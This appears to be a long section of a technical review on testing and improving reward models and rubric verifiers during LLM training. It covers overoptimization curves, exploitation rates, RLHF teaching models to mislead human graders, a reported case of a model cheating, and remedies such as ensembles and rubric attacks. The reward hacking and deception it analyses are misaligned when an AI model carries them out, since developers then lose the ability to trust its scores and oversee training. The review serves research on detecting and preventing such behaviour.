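For best-of-n, the case for measuring accuracy on the outputs the overseer scores highest is strong and hardly depends on these correlations. Recovery on the policy's own outputs, at the planned $n$, is the result users will get, apart from sampling error and any difference between the test prompts and theirs. A developer needs a forecast only if they can't make that measurement, and may then reasonably rely on a benchmark that tests how well the overseer picks the best of several answers.

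For reinforcement learning, none of these studies shows that a measure weighted towards the highest-scored outputs predicts the result of training better than pairwise accuracy. Wen and colleagues found no difference, Frick and colleagues found that pairwise accuracy predicted better, and Malik and colleagues found that the reward model's lineage mattered more than either. A good result on the highest-scored outputs therefore justifies a trial run with the actual policy, prompts and settings, but not confidence in its outcome. A poor result is still a good reason to reject an overseer, because training will reinforce the bad outputs it scores highly.

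A better test would compare overseers that have the same accuracy but make their mistakes at different points in their own rankings. Researchers could build them by adding errors to a good reward model's scores, only near the top for some overseers and only near the bottom for others. If measures of accuracy at the top are useful for reinforcement learning, they should predict which of these overseers will train better policies, which overall accuracy cannot do. Comparing measures on ordinary overseers takes far more training runs. Distinguishing a measure with a correlation of 0.8 from one with 0.6 would take about 100 trained policies for each, or somewhat fewer if both are tested on the same policies.

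## Testing the overseer again as training proceeds

An overseer that passes a test before training can become unreliable later, even if it stays the same, because training changes the outputs it has to grade.

Suppose a starting policy writes good answers 30% of the time, plainly bad ones 69% of the time and deceptively bad ones 1% of the time. The overseer gives good answers 0.9, plainly bad ones 0.2 and deceptive ones 1.0, so it misjudges only 1% of what it grades. The exponential formula for the ideal policy shows how the shares change as the KL penalty gets weaker:

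| | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 30% | 92% | 80% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers | 1% | 8% | 20% | 83% |
| Accuracy of the overseer | 99% | 92% | 80% | 17% |

At first, training against this overseer triples the share of good answers. With a weaker penalty, the deceptive answers come to dominate and the overseer's accuracy falls sharply, even though it gives each kind of answer the same score as before.

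Any guarantee based on the first test also stops holding as training proceeds. A developer might find that 95% of held-out outputs scoring above 0.8 are good, and rely on that figure throughout training. As Wan and colleagues explain, such a figure holds only while new outputs come from the same pool as the held-out ones. It can hold for a policy that no longer changes, but each round of training against the overseer changes the pool.

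### How the reference grade rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. Their reference was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they used to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained the overseers, reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a policy against each overseer and tracked how the reference model graded the policy's outputs during training.

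They measured how far the policy had moved as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Two simple curves fitted the gain $R$ in the reference grade, measured in standard deviations:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the overseer and the method (this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty). For best-of-n, $\alpha$ is how fast the grade rises at first and $\beta$ is how strongly the curve bends down. The slope of that curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the grade peaks at

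$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

At the peak, the gain is half what it would have been if the initial slope had continued. At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the selected outputs are no better than the starting policy's. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. This curve cannot be right very close to $d=0$, because its slope there would be infinite.

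Small errors in early measurements can greatly change the peak that the curve predicts. For best-of-n, dividing the gain by $d$ gives a straight line, $\alpha - \beta d$, so two measurements are enough in principle to locate the peak. Suppose best-of-4 raises the reference grade by 0.64 standard deviations and best-of-16 raises it by 0.90. The line through these points puts the peak at about 160 draws. But if the second figure is really 0.86, the peak is at 54 draws, and if it is 0.94, at about 1,150. Gao and colleagues did predict well from their curve, which they chose using data up to 1,000 draws and then confirmed at 60,000. A developer with a few hundred expert grades can't expect the same precision, and should measure the grade as the run goes on.

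Larger overseers withstood more optimization. Both constants for best-of-n changed smoothly with the overseer's size, and for reinforcement learning the researchers could keep $\alpha$ fixed and let only $\beta$ vary. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, overseers of every size were barely better than chance. Training an overseer for four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the reference grade, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The researchers tried only two policy sizes. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its reference grade peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

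The KL penalty worked no better than stopping the run early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Replacing the overseer during the run should help more. Suppose a developer collects new labels and trains a new reward model for each of $k$ rounds, and each round moves the policy by $d/k$. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

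$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the benefit of the new overseers. Gao and colleagues derived this formula without testing it, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores can't cause the fall, because more selection never does harm under such noise. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to outputs unlike those the overseer learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

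Their reference was a reward model from the same family as the overseers. If it shared some of the overseers' errors, quality fell by more than they measured. Their policies were also too weak to manipulate an overseer deliberately, and they warn that the curves may break down for models that can. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that such models already exist or soon will.

### Regrading what the policy has just learned

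Mahmoud and colleagues developed a more current method for overseers that use rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and on science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other training settings the same. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions. The training verifier and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both graded the answers, using the same rubrics.

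Their main measure, the *exploitation rate*, is the share of newly credited criteria, by rubric weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the verifier newly credits four criteria with weights 3, 3, 2 and 2, and the whole panel rejects one of weight 3 and one of weight 2, the rate is 5/10, or 50%.

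| | GPT-4o-mini as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | rises from 39% to 65% | stays between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rises from 63% to 75% | stays between 19% and 28% |

The rise occurred with larger policies too. With 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, the rate on medical questions also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate is sensitive because it covers only new credits. Suppose a verifier has credited 1,000 equally weighted criteria, 10% of them wrongly, and then credits another 100, of which 65 are wrong. The error rate among all credits rises only from 10% to 15%, while the exploitation rate is 65%.

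But some new credits would appear even if the policy never changed, because it would answer the same question differently each time and the verifier would credit some criteria in one answer that it hadn't credited in the other. Some of those credits would be wrong, so the exploitation rate would be above zero without any training. A developer should therefore compute the rate for two sets of answers from the starting policy and use it as a baseline. In these runs, the clearest evidence of exploitation is the rise in the rate, since part of the initial 39% or 63% probably comes from the verifier's ordinary mistakes.

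GPT-5.4 then described why the verifier had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types of failure:

- In 36% of cases the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, the answer might list only two symptoms when the criterion asked for three.
- In 35% the verifier credited something the answer never stated, because it seemed to follow from the rest.
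- In 29% the verifier matched too loosely, for instance by accepting a related concept or a mention of the general topic.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both verifiers and hardly changed during training. If that holds elsewhere, a developer who reads the errors from the first few checkpoints will see most of what the policy will later exploit. However, categories this broad could hide a new trick that fits one of them.

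To check the panel's results, Mahmoud and colleagues ran the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was not part of the training or the panel, graded the answers.

| Training step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 350 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, weak verifier | 0.214 | 0.255 | 0.293 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
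| HealthBench, strong verifier | 0.214 | 0.266 | 0.303 | 0.317 | 0.319 | 0.316 |
| Panel score, weak verifier | 0.246 | 0.332 | 0.365 | 0.369 | 0.379 | 0.360 |

When the policy was trained against the weak verifier, its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then declined, while the score the verifier gave it kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the policy lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the loss calculated from their published scores is 19%. At the end of training, the policy was still clearly better on this benchmark than at the start. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact step of the peak may be partly due to chance.

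### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

A panel of leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no other judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and drew ten answers to each question. Then they calculated how probable the same policy found those answers with the rubric in view and without it. The *self-internalization gap* is the average difference per token:

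$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\log p_{\text{without rubric}} - \log p_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

A gap of −0.3 means that a typical token is about 35% more probable when the policy is given the rubric. The gap shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

The policy has a lot to learn from the answers it gives with the rubric. On medical questions, the untrained policy had a panel score of 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 with it. None of the runs reached 0.75 without the rubric. The score with the rubric stayed high throughout training against the weak verifier, so the gap didn't shrink merely because the answers given with the rubric got worse.

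Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. For the three policy sizes trained against GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, stopping where the gap was closest to zero would have given a panel score at most 0.13% (apparently percentage points) below its peak. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score would have given a panel score 0.45% to 1.81% below the peak. Even the larger losses are small, because the panel's score fell only slightly after its peak.

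The gap takes little enough compute to measure often, but it applies only to overseers with a written rubric that the policy can follow when shown it. Measuring the gap also can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself. With the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet the policy had become worse according to judges that did not use the rubric.

### What the rubric leaves out

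Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel models compare the fully trained policy with the starting one. On the medical run with the strong verifier, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. These are their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7:

| | Complete | Factually correct | Concise | Relevant | Safe | Overall |
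|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.56 | 4.85 | 5.71 | 5.91 | 5.76 | 4.91 |
| After training | 5.63 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 4.82 | 5.61 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer. Less than 9% penalizes errors or unwanted content. The policy learned to write answers nearly three times as long, with more correct claims and more false ones. A better verifier applies such a rubric more accurately but doesn't add the missing penalties. The overall rating fell in all four runs, but with the strong verifier it fell only about half as much on medical questions and about a fifth as much in science.

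The policy's HealthBench score did not reveal this problem. It rose from 0.214 to 0.316 in the same run. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three quarters of their weight is for including something in the response. So an outside benchmark is a weak check if it has the same bias as the training rubric.

The preference for the starting policy also calls for some caution. The judges without a rubric were told to count false claims, to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, and to rate conciseness. These instructions probably made them harsher on the trained policy than others would have, and Mahmoud and colleagues report no physician judgments of the same comparisons. A lower rating for factual correctness is still a serious result for medical advice, so anyone who trains against a rubric should regularly compare the current policy with the starting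 one without using the rubric.

### People as graders after training

Training can also make a policy's outputs harder for people to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models that are now well out of date. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten to judge a computer program, without knowing whether the output came from before or after training. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the outputs correct more often.

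On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% in two question-answering experiments, and from 30% to 48% in programming. People spent as much time on the later outputs as on the earlier ones. After training, the arguments in wrong answers were more consistent and the made-up evidence was more convincing, and wrong programs more often passed the tests that people wrote for them.

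A later review of the code casts doubt on how far these figures apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable, as judged by GPT-4o. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't judge whether the answer was right, and the policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

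Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the question-answering experiments with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts alone can't explain the original result. They did not repeat the part with human judges and don't dispute that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead.

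The original study therefore shows that people can get worse at judging a policy after training, at least when the overseer can't check the facts. It provides little evidence of how much worse they would get with a well-informed overseer. Its design is still worth copying. A developer can give the same graders answers to the same questions from before and after training, in random order, and compare how many wrong answers they accept from each set.

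Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, gives another reason not to rely on a grader's first impression. The study secretly swapped people's stated preferences between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, so asking graders to confirm their earlier choices is a poor check. In a separate experiment, half of the preference labels were corrupted, and best-of-n selection did no better than picking at random, although the selected outputs' scores kept rising with $n$. They would rise for any overseer whose scores vary, because the highest of many scores is on average higher than the highest of a few.

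### A routine for a training run

The developer needs a panel of graders that has no part in the training and a fixed set of prompts that the policy doesn't train on. Before the run starts, the panel sets a baseline by grading outputs from the starting policy, drawn as described earlier for the first test.

Evenly spaced checkpoints are a reasonable default, because $d$ grew at a roughly steady rate in the runs without a KL penalty that Gao and colleagues studied. Mahmoud and colleagues tested every 25 steps, or 19 times in their longest runs. Three panel members graded 300 answers at each test, for about 17,000 gradings in total. The training verifier graded about a million answers in the same medical run, so the panel added less than 2% to the number of gradings, though each panel grading costs more.

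Wan and colleagues propose that at each checkpoint the developer give the held-out panel the outputs that the training overseer passed, and report the fraction the panel rejects. They proposed this for robots, where nobody had yet tried it on a learned overseer, but it works equally well for text. If the overseer gives numerical scores, the developer can draw 16 outputs per prompt and have the panel regrade the one with the highest score. This gives an earlier warning than regrading a single random output, because the current policy's top-scored outputs resemble what the policy will ordinarily write later. The panel should also grade a few random outputs to measure the policy's current quality.

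With one top-scored output for each of 300 prompts, a rejection rate of 10% has a margin of error of about ±3.4 percentage points. If the rate is 15% at the next checkpoint, the rise of 5 points has a margin of about ±5 points and could be due to chance, but a rise to 20% would be clear. To detect smaller changes, the developer must use more prompts or combine several checkpoints.

Wan and colleagues also suggest a measure of how much of the improvement is real:

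$$\text{Share of the gain that transfers} = \frac{\text{gain in the panel's score}}{\text{gain in the training overseer's score}}$$

If the overseer's average score has risen by 0.20 and the panel's by 0.12, the panel's gain is 60% of the overseer's. A share below 100% is no reason to stop training, because selecting for high scores favours outputs that the overseer overrates, even when the overseer is good. A falling share is more worrying. If the overseer's score then rises by another 0.03 while the panel's falls by 0.01, the latest training has made the policy worse. The share is unreliable when the overseer's score has hardly changed, so both gains should appear next to it.

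The panel's score is a better basis for deciding when to stop training than the exploitation rate. In the science run with the weak verifier, the exploitation rate was already 63% at the first checkpoint, but the panel's score later rose from 0.302 to 0.357. A rule to stop when the panel rejects most of the new credits would have ended that run before nearly all of its improvement. The exploitation rate is more useful for diagnosing what is going wrong.

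A simple rule is to test every 50 steps, stop after three tests in a row that fail to improve on the best earlier score by at least 0.005, and go back to the checkpoint with that score. On the published figures, it would have worked like this:

| Run and measure | Stops at step | Goes back to step | Score there | Best score in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier, panel | 400 | 250 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
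| Science, weak verifier, panel | 350 | 200 | 0.353 | 0.357 |
| Medical, weak verifier, HealthBench | 350 | 200 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| Medical, strong verifier, HealthBench | 450 | 300 | 0.317 | 0.319 |

The rule loses very little and doesn't stop the good run early. The training verifier's own score would have been useless here, because in every run it peaked at or just before the last checkpoint. But the three tests and the 0.005 margin suit these runs, so other developers should set the margin from how much the panel's score varies when they regrade new answers from the same policy.

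The developer should also pause a run, even while the panel's score is rising, if serious flaws such as dangerous medical advice or cheating on the task become clearly more common in the top-scored outputs. The same applies if judges who compare the current policy with the starting policy, without the rubric, prefer the starting policy. In either case the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint and repair the overseer or the rubric before continuing.

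The chosen checkpoint needs one more test on new prompts because of the winner's curse. The developer must also keep the panel's scores out of training. Choosing among 19 checkpoints does little to favor policies that the panel overrates, but a developer who uses the same panel and prompts to compare hundreds of runs will gradually select for them.

### Errors the panel shares with the overseer

If the panel overrates the same outputs as the training overseer, both scores will rise together and the developer will see no problem. A panel reduces this risk if it uses models from several companies, or if it works differently from the overseer, for example by running code or looking up sources. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, neither training verifier was fully separate from the panel, because OpenAI made both verifiers and one of the panel's models, GPT-5.4.

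Requiring a unanimous rejection makes shared errors harder to find. Suppose each panel member independently overlooks 20% of the wrong credits. All three will reject a wrong credit only 51% of the time, while at least two will reject it 90% of the time. The unanimous rule also produces fewer false alarms. If each member wrongly rejects 10% of valid credits, a unanimous panel rejects 0.1% of them and a majority rejects 2.8%. The rate from the unanimous rule is therefore a cautious estimate, but a single member with the same blind spot as the overseer is enough to hide an exploit.

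Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. These are the results on their 100-point accuracy measure:

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Single panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel of three models did no better than one of them alone. Either the models mostly make the same mistakes, or the experts' own inconsistency keeps any grader from scoring much higher. GPT-OSS-120B also agreed with the experts as closely as the panel did, so when the panel rejects 15% to 28% of that verifier's new credits, we can't tell how often the verifier is wrong and how often the panel is. The comparison between the weak and the strong verifier is more reliable, since GPT-4o-mini was clearly less accurate than the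 rest.

These answers came from GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies, so the test can't show whether the panel stays accurate on outputs that a verifier has already wrongly accepted. As with an overseer, a panel's test results can become outdated as training proceeds. Wan and colleagues recommend measuring the overseer's error on outputs from the first and last checkpoints, labelling both sets the same way, and the same check works for the panel.

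Experts could grade a shuffled set of 100 top-scored outputs that the panel approved at the first checkpoint and 100 that it approved at the last, without knowing which checkpoint each came from. If they reject 5 of the first group and 20 of the second, the policy has probably learned to write outputs that the overseer and the panel both overrate. The experts need enough time and the means to check facts, because outputs that two sets of models overrate may also persuade a hurried person.

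## Improving the overseer where its scores are highest

Near the top of its ranking, an overseer may fail to tell excellent answers from good ones, score equally good answers differently, or give poor answers the highest scores. A developer should find out which of these has happened before changing anything, because a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, criteria that force a choice between two good answers can reward differences that don't matter.

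### Separating excellent answers from good ones

Competent answers usually meet most of a rubric's criteria, so many of them tie near full marks. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to write criteria that break these ties. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The researchers then collect answers to the same prompt from other models and improve the rubric in rounds:

1. Score every answer in the pool with the current rubric.
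2. Take the two answers with the highest scores.
3. Show GPT-4.1 both answers and the rubric, and have it add or rewrite criteria so that the rubric separates them.

One of their prompts describes a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. In two answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a clot in the cavernous sinus, a network of veins behind the eyes, and called it an emergency. Both answers scored 18 out of 20, but only one recommended an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 added a criterion for the scan and a few others, which changed the scores to 25/27 and 22/27. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy would now multiply the better answer's weight by a factor three times as large as the other's, instead of treating the two alike.

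To test the method, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 health prompts, once for each of five kinds of rubric. GPT-4.1-mini checked which criteria each answer met. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's answers to new prompts with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model from the same family. Before training, the policy won 10.8% of such comparisons.

On 1,000 training prompts, they also checked how often each kind of rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. The high-quality pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the low-quality pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base.

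| Answers used to refine the rubric | Correct on high-quality pairs | Correct on low-quality pairs | Health win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair from a weaker model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair from a strong model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four strong pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four strong pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

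Even the best rubrics ordered fewer than half of the high-quality pairs correctly, but this doesn't show that they were worse than chance, because the researchers counted ties as errors and don't report how many there were. Suppose a rubric orders 48% of pairs correctly, ties on 30% and reverses 22%. A tie teaches the policy no preference between the two answers, while a reversed pair teaches it the wrong preference. This rubric would teach the right preference more than twice as often as the wrong one, so the policy could improve. A tester should report correct, tied and reversed pairs separately, because a single accuracy figure below 50% could describe either a useful overseer or a harmful one.

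The second and third rows give the best evidence that accuracy among good answers matters in reinforcement learning. Each of these rubrics used one pair of answers. The pair from the weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave slightly better accuracy on low-quality answers, but the pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave better accuracy on high-quality answers and a better policy. The last two rows support this less well, since the rubrics that trained the best policy were slightly less accurate on high-quality pairs than those that trained the second-best. With 1,000 prompts, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, so neither comparison is conclusive. The last two kinds of rubric also improved accuracy on low-quality pairs, which may have contributed to their better results.

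Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the final policies, so that a difference in preferences between writer and judge couldn't distort the comparison. But part of the higher win rate could then come from the policy learning GPT-4.1's preferences. The rise in HealthBench scores suggests that the improvement was real, although HealthBench mostly rewards answers for including things, as these rubrics probably do. Only 6.6% of the changes to the health rubrics introduced penalties, so the method does little about the long answers full of mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues found after rubric training.

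In longer runs, policies trained on the unrefined rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then got worse. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four varied pairs began to decline much later.

Using strong answers to train a reward model was less successful. A reward model trained on pairs of the policy's own answers had a win rate of 26.8%, better than the unrefined rubrics. Training it on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers lowered the win rate to 22.4%. Using both kinds of answers raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged, so the extra answers may mainly have taught the reward model about style. The researchers note that other teams have trained good reward models on strong models' answers, but with up to 20 million examples instead of about 5,000.

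### When a tie is the right answer

Some ties should stay, because there is no reason to prefer one of the tied answers. For example, the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has at least six equally good answers, counting the doubles champions. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Discretizing Reward Models* that a leading reward model, Skywork V1, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and the doubles champion Robert Farah −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, at −18.8, slightly above Farah.

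They propose two measures in place of a single accuracy. *Discriminative ability* is how often the overseer scores the better of two unequal answers higher, and *specificity* is how often it treats two equally good answers as equal:

$$D = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \;\big|\; a \text{ is better than } b\big)$$

$$S = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \;\big|\; a \text{ and } b \text{ are equally good}\big)$$

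Differences smaller than the tolerance $\varepsilon$ count as ties. On the Wimbledon question, with $\varepsilon = 3$, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25%. Most benchmarks contain only pairs in which one answer is better, so they can't measure specificity. A reward model could get every such pair right and still rank equally good answers by length or tone.

GRPO makes this fault worse. Suppose all sixteen answers to a prompt are equally good and their scores differ only by noise. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so the highest-scoring answer gets an advantage of about 1.8 whether the noise is 0.1 or 0.001. If the noise were random, the resulting updates would mostly cancel over many prompts. But if the overseer gives slightly higher scores to answers that contain a certain phrase, every such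 group pushes the policy towards that phrase.

Viswanathan and colleagues reduce the problem by grouping scores. They score each answer four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the reward model's network, and use the variation to estimate how uncertain the score is. They then group answers whose scores probably differ by less than a set margin, and replace each score with the rank of its group. The method made GRPO about 15% slower.

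On a test with several correct answers per prompt, grouping raised Skywork V1's specificity from 42% to 53% and lowered its discriminative ability from 99% to 97%. For another reward model, GRM, grouping raised specificity from 41% to 79% but lowered discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. GRM's accuracy fell further, from 83% to 35%, on the benchmark's own measure, which requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one.

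The training results are more encouraging. One experiment used a reward model built from preference pairs, of which 80% rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores hedged more and more, and eventually followed instructions less well. Grouping the scores largely prevented this. Another experiment compared raw and grouped scores for four published reward models, on three benchmarks and at two KL penalties. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the other 14 showed no clear difference. With only three runs per setting, moderate harm from grouping could have gone unnoticed.

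Before adding a criterion to break a tie, a developer should check whether the tied answers differ in quality. Two experts could independently choose the better answer in each of 50 tied pairs. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 25 pairs, and rarely on more than 32. If they agree on 40, they can probably name what the rubric is missing, but if they agree on only 27, the rubric should probably leave the answers tied. The experts should also give their reasons, since they may agree only because both prefer the longer answer.

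### Using several reward models

When a poor answer gets a top score from a reward model, the cause may be an accident of how that model was trained. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. They took the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

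$$r_{\text{penalised}} = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

Suppose the five models score an honest answer between 0.70 and 0.80, with an average of 0.75, and give an exploit 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. The exploit has the higher average, 0.82. The lowest-score rule rejects it because its lowest score is 0.2, while the honest answer's is at least 0.70. The variance penalty rejects the exploit only if $\lambda$ is large enough. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the exploit still wins, 0.77 to 0.75, and at $\lambda = 1$ it loses, 0.72 to 0.75.

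The experiments used small models that are now out of date, with a larger reward model as the reference. For best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its scores prevented overoptimization. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. With that share of wrong labels, ensembles improved the final result by about 75% over a single reward model, compared with about 30% when all the labels were right. In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced overoptimization, but a small KL penalty was also needed to stop it completely.

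An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. If the training data favours long answers, five reward models trained on it will all favour them too. A later paper, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024), found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Viswanathan and colleagues also tried averaging four noisy scores from a single reward model, a much weaker kind of ensemble, and found it no better than using the raw score. A developer should check whether the members disagree about the poor answers that score highest. If all the members score those answers highly, adding more of the same kind won't help.

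### Attacking the rubric before training

A poor answer can also get full marks because the rubric omits something. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. This answer gets full marks if the rubric checks only the name of the capital.

Their method, RubricArmor, looks for such answers before training starts. One model tries to write a plausible answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. A verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

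On nine sets of preference pairs, with each tie counted as half right, the resulting rubrics averaged 77.1% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the tie-breaking method of Zhang and colleagues. Removing either part of the attack lowered accuracy. It was 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws but didn't write a flawed answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but didn't aim for a flaw. The rubrics hardly grew, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one of the benchmarks, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

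Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies against each kind of rubric. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. On one benchmark that corrects for answer length, the strongest of the three policies, Qwen3-4B, had a win rate of 42.4% with RubricArmor and 41.9% with the tie-breaking method. They describe their evidence that the method reduces reward hacking as indirect. Their results are for finished policies, so they don't show whether quality peaked and then fell during training.

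By default, the same model plays the attacker, the judge and the repairer, so the method can miss any flaw that this model doesn't recognise. The developer could also supply real flawed answers, such as those an independent panel rejected during an earlier training run. These would show what a policy learned to exploit, which may differ from what the attacker tries.

If the verifier credits an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, a better rubric won't help, and the developer should use a stronger verifier. The developer should also split criteria that have several parts, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that partly met criteria caused about a third of the wrong credits.

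### Rewarding different criteria at each step

A policy can learn a shortcut for satisfying a criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, because the criterion earns the same reward at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such shortcuts less reliable by dropping a new random 30% to 50% of a prompt's criteria at every training step, while keeping at least three. It scores all sixteen answers to the prompt on the criteria that remain. Tests always use the full rubric. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

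Suppose one answer beats its group's average on a single criterion of weight 3, and another does so by the same margin on three criteria of weight 1 each. With the full rubric, both have the same advantage. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, the first answer loses its whole advantage half the time and the second only one time in eight. Dropout makes credit less certain for answers that rely on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

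They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy on a separate benchmark. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same benchmark climbed to 72%. These are the reference scores at the peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600:

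| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but barely changed the peak on medical questions. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a worse result late in training than dropping none. Dropping similar criteria together worked somewhat better than dropping criteria independently, because otherwise a near-copy of a dropped criterion still rewards the same trick. If a rubric states one requirement three times, dropping half the criteria independently removes all three copies only about one time in eight.

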